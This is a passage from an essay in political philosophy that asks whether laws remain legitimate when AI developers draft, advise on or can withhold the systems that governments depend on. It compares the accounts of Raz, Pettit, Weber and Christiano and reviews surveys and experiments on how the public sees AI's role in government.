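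Raz's account is the most favourable to expert committees, because they may well write better rules than a parliament would. But it rules out a committee whose members only protect their employers' sales, since they would not be trying to weigh the reasons that apply to the people affected.

### Legislators rely on one developer's system

A legislature might instead keep the formal power to decide but get its advice and drafts from a single developer's model. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to come to produce and enforce law, and cites a plan by the United Arab Emirates to use AI in drafting legislation nationally. Some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and help draft opinions.

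Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture". Only a few companies make the leading models, so one model might help write a statute and also help a judge interpret it. Any slant in the model would then affect the law twice, and the court would be a weaker check on the legislature's mistakes than it appears.

Relying on one model can be a problem even if it is better than human advisers. Suppose that advisers in each of the 50 American states independently get an important definition wrong 10 percent of the time. On average, five states will have a bad law, which they can fix by learning from the others. Now suppose that all 50 states use one model that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. The average falls to 2.5 states, but there is a 5 percent chance that every state makes the same mistake at once, leaving no state with a better law to copy.

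People usually defend relying on AI in lawmaking by arguing that expertise improves law. This is a serious argument on Raz's account, because he holds that authority exists to help people act on their reasons. But he also requires lawmakers to weigh those reasons themselves. If a legislator passes a draft that she can't assess, the model has done the weighing instead, in a way shaped by the developer's training. Kolt adds that AI could produce rules faster than people can learn them, or justify them with reasoning that people can't follow. Citizens would then struggle to find out whether their lawmakers' reliance on the model was justified.

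Democratic theorists have a more basic reply. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge gives you a reason to believe her diagnosis, but it doesn't entitle her to operate without your consent. Raz has answered that this shows only that expertise isn't sufficient for political authority, and it may still be necessary. Fabienne Peter argues that the evidence often doesn't determine which political decision is right, so even a perfect expert couldn't say. Much of AI policy is like this. A model might estimate how many jobs and lives a rule would affect, but no calculation settles how to trade jobs against lives.

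Raz's emphasis on expertise could also be awkward for regulators. He thought a government may lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. A developer's safety engineers could similarly say that they know their own model better than any official. Raz's answer is that some problems need one rule for everybody, regardless of who knows most. An engineer may be right that her company's next training run is safe, but she can't make its rivals slow down. She therefore has a reason to obey a common limit on the pace of development, though she might have none to defer to an official's technical opinion.

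Kolt also worries that AI agents may write the rules that govern AI agents. He cites the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which several Claude models helped to draft. Anthropic's staff could reject anything the models wrote, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems. Legislators can also reject what an AI system drafts, as long as they have their own drafting lawyers and enough time to disagree with it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how an organisation redesigns its procedures around a system and its staff become skilled at working with it rather than bypassing it. When this happens in a legislature, its members begin to lose the ability to reject the system's drafts.

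### A rule that legislators dare not pass

Dependence on a developer can stop a law from being passed. Suppose a legislature drops a safety rule because the developer might withdraw a system that tax collection and cyber defence rely on. No statute exists to call illegitimate, but citizens may have lost some of their control over what becomes law. The four accounts differ most on this case.

Christiano (2010), in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, argues that private firms must obey a democratic assembly's laws and also, within limits, cooperate with its aims, even when this somewhat reduces their profits. On this view, a developer that withdrew its system to defeat a safety rule would violate democratic norms, even if the withdrawal was legal.

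Christiano's duty is owed to an assembly and to a government that is pursuing the assembly's aims, so it would not force companies to help a government do terrible things that fall outside those aims. Congress had never voted for the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, so the company's refusal was not clearly a breach of the duty. Refusing to serve the government at all because Congress had passed an inconvenient audit law would be much closer to a breach.

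Raz's test can favour giving way, because if losing the system would hurt people more than the safety rule would help them, legislators serve the public by dropping the rule. That seems right as advice to legislators when they vote, but it leaves out what was wrong with becoming so dependent on the system. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues more generally that democratic authority rests partly on the morality of its procedures, and that Raz's service conception can't accommodate this.

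On Pettit's account, the citizens have lost control even if the developer says nothing, because their control lasts only while the developer tolerates it. A drought may also force legislators to abandon a farm policy, but a drought has no will, so that really is tough luck. A single developer, with a board and a chief executive, can decide what it wants from a government and withhold its system until it gets it. A bond market falls between the two, because its thousands of investors mostly act separately.

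Legitimacy in Weber's sense depends on people believing that an authority is legitimate, so a legislature that was no longer free would still have it as long as nobody found out. This is a good reason not to treat public confidence as evidence that a legislature is free.

### A head of government who needs nobody

The final case is a president who uses AI to run the state without statutes or civil servants. He has a stronger legal justification than a company would, because courts have let American officials act against individual firms under broad existing laws. This is illegitimate on both democratic accounts because no assembly has made the rules. Pettit thinks winning an election isn't enough to make it legitimate, because citizens also need ways to contest government decisions between elections.

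On Weber's account, such a ruler could be highly legitimate. He might be popular, and his AI systems might pay pensions on time. But Weber also thought that rulers particularly need the belief of their own administrative staff, who carry out their orders. AI could remove that need. The president's orders would still take effect even if citizens and officials stopped believing in his right to rule.

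Raz's account has the most trouble here. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects that it can't deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger criticism than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. Raz's defenders could reply that a real president would rarely pass the test, because nobody knows best about everything and because citizens would have few ways to check whether he was weighing their reasons once he had bypassed the legislature and the civil service. But these are practical obstacles, and a sufficiently capable AI adviser might remove some of them.

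An emergency is the best excuse for such a ruler. In an encyclopedia entry, Peter asks whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when a threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe might say that all three conditions now hold. The claim about evidence is the weakest, because nobody can yet reliably tell which models will be dangerous. An emergency also justifies only specific, temporary measures, but a machine-run administration would be hard to dismantle afterwards.

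Kolt describes a further danger of replacing officials with AI agents, which could find and punish even the smallest infractions. Human agencies can't catch every offence, which leaves some room for civil disobedience and for people to challenge a law before its penalties ruin them. Whoever controlled the agents could also decide whom to spare. A government could use that power to suppress dissent, and a developer could use it to protect its business.

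Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is creating a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, because the categories of law don't apply to it. An AI agent is not a legal person, and no sanction can deter it. Veitch thinks that authoritarian states are losing control of this power just as democratic ones are, and that worrying about AI in the wrong hands misses the main problem.

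Veitch's argument moves too quickly from claims about the machine to conclusions about the people behind it. Courts can't put a car on trial either, but they can punish its driver and make its manufacturer pay. Minnesota's ban on nudification software binds xAI whether or not its chatbot Grok understands the ban. Veitch would have a much stronger case if nobody could control or stop an AI agent, but then the main problem would be the loss of control, whether or not the law had a category for it.

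His point about secrecy is more persuasive. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that governments buy surveillance systems from the companies they are supposed to regulate and often prefer not to reveal how the systems work. Trade-secret law also shields the companies from public review. A head of government who ruled through such systems could leave citizens, and even judges, unable to find out who made a decision and why.

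### Where the accounts agree

| Case | Democratic procedure | Raz | Pettit | Weber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company lobbies openly and wins | Legitimate if opponents had a fair hearing | Legitimate if the law serves people well | Legitimate if citizens can contest and reverse it | Legitimate while people trust the procedure |
| Private bodies set standards that the law adopts | Acceptable for means, not for aims | Acceptable if the experts weigh the public's reasons | Acceptable if a public body can really change them | Respect for experts may be enough |
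| Legislators rely on one developer's system | Acceptable while they debate and can reject its drafts | May improve law, but people must be able to check | Illegitimate once they can't do without it | Unaffected unless people object |
| A legislature avoids a rule for fear of losing a system | The developer does wrong if it would use its power | Giving way may be right | Illegitimate even if the developer asks for nothing | Unaffected while hidden |
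| A head of government rules through AI alone | Illegitimate | Doubtful, though an expert ruler might pass | Illegitimate | Could be high if the ruler is popular |

All four accounts are compatible with open lobbying, and none of the three normative ones can safely be used to defend a president who rules through machines. Much of the disagreement concerns reliance and fear, which are also the hardest to observe. A legislature can act without settling these disagreements. If it can replace any supplier and has its own experts, it can meet both Pettit's and Christiano's standards, and it will probably make better laws by Raz's standard too.

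### Power that nobody uses

Pettit's account supports the claim that a developer's power to resist the law undermines legitimacy even if the developer never uses it. A company that could safely defy an order but always complies would be obeying the law only by choice, much as Pettit's kind master could mistreat his slaves but chooses not to.

Christiano rejects the general form of this claim. In a note to his 2010 article, he says that capitalists' greater power does not by itself abridge democratic norms, but that their willingness to exercise it can undermine equality. This view seems fairer to a company that became powerful by making something useful and does not intend to misuse its power.

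The claim may also be too broad. Any army could overthrow its government, but most people don't think every state with an army is illegitimate. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, goes further, arguing that nobody could ever be free on Pettit's definition, because a large enough group of citizens could overpower anyone.

An AI developer is already organised, whereas millions of citizens would have to find each other and agree before they could overpower anyone. Soldiers who plan a coup risk prison if one of them talks, but a chief executive with a system that the state can't replace might only need to make a decision. The same would be true of a president whose army consisted of machines that obeyed him unconditionally. The legislature would then depend on his permission to meet, even if he never withdrew it.

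Power can also have effects before anyone uses it. Legislators can't know whether a developer would withdraw its system, so a cautious legislator will avoid the risk. Christiano's distinction between having power and being willing to use it is morally sound but doesn't help them much. A well-meaning developer would have to make its restraint credible, for instance by signing a contract that forbids it to cut off service during a regulatory dispute. Even then, the public would depend on a court to enforce the contract in time.

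It is therefore more plausible that unused power undermines legitimacy only when one organised actor could defy the law with little harm to itself and nobody could take that ability away within a reasonable time. No developer is known to have such power now. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 within hours of an order whose legal basis was doubtful.

Governments can also prevent this problem without accusing anyone of bad intentions. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to prepare exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A parliament could require its ministries to do the same.

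### Whom people want to govern AI

Opinion surveys show that neither the government nor companies have much sociological legitimacy in this field in the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various bodies to manage the development and use of AI in the public's best interests. Forty-one percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies, compared with 26 percent for the federal government.

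In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Even so, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while only 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

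Trust in governments to regulate AI varies a lot between countries. Pew interviewed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government to regulate the use of AI effectively, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own government, with 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusting it. Some of that trust was probably in the new Republican president rather than in the government as an institution.

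British respondents clearly preferred public control. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). Of these, 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75 percent wanted the government or independent regulators to oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone.

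Most Americans also want independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 72 percent wanted independent safety testing. This is some support for private evaluators, as long as developers don't control them.

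All of these surveys predate the security incidents of 2026. The NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms is more recent but less informative about who should govern. NDTV Profit reports that two in three voters in that poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Lau and colleagues note that more than half also gave heavy weight to AI and data centres when choosing a candidate.

Neither account gives the exact wording of the question or the number of people NBC asked. An exit poll leaves out everyone who didn't vote, and answers to a question about both AI and data centres may reflect anger about electricity bills as much as fear of superintelligence. Most importantly, the results show that politicians have a reason to act but not whose action the public would accept as legitimate, because a voter who thinks AI is harmful might want Congress, a state or a president acting alone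 to regulate it.

### Experiments on AI in public decisions

Survey experiments can isolate what people object to by changing one detail of a decision at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge different ways of making EU policy: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, and politicians deciding with information from AI.

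Respondents thought citizens had the most say (input legitimacy) when politicians decided alone. They rated politicians advised by AI as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and of the results. They tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. So people seem willing to accept AI advice as long as an elected person makes the decision, though the politicians in the experiment did not depend on a single company for that advice.

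Explaining an algorithm's decisions can increase people's trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) used scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. An explanation increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, although the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. A government that published a model's code but couldn't explain the model's decisions might therefore gain little trust.

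A good result can also make people overlook a bad process. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to judge companies' automated decisions. Decisions with good outcomes seemed more legitimate, and an appeal process helped when the outcome was bad. Neither was enough to make a decision seem legitimate if it used a morally dubious factor such as race. The study didn't test laws, but its results suggest that a government could win acceptance for AI by delivering benefits before it answers questions about the process.

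Some people would go further than AI advice. In 2021, researchers at Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an algorithm. About 51 percent of Europeans were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were against. Many of the Europeans in favour may have been expressing a low opinion of politicians. The question was also hypothetical, so the answers don't show whether they would obey an algorithm that raised their taxes.

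Even if 51 percent of people supported rule by an algorithm, that would not give the algorithm a right to rule the other 49 percent. On Christiano's account, a majority can't vote away everyone's equal say. People can also be wrong about legitimacy, as they were in the many countries where most once accepted that women should not vote.

AI makes it especially risky to treat belief in a power's legitimacy as proof of it, because a developer's own system could help create that belief. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single conversation could shift political opinions, at least for a while. Companies or presidents with an assistant that people consult every day could use it to keep telling the public that their power was good for it. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that people's acceptance of a power does not justify it if the power itself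 produced that acceptance.

Public opinion still matters, in a more limited way, to whether lawmaking is legitimate. A law that citizens reject is harder to enforce, and a government that can't enforce its laws does little for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anna Stilz's view that institutions should in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them. When most people say that regulators should be able to stop a dangerous product, a legislature that ignores them owes them a reason. To judge that reason, they need to be able to find out whether it came from the legislature itself or from an AI developer.
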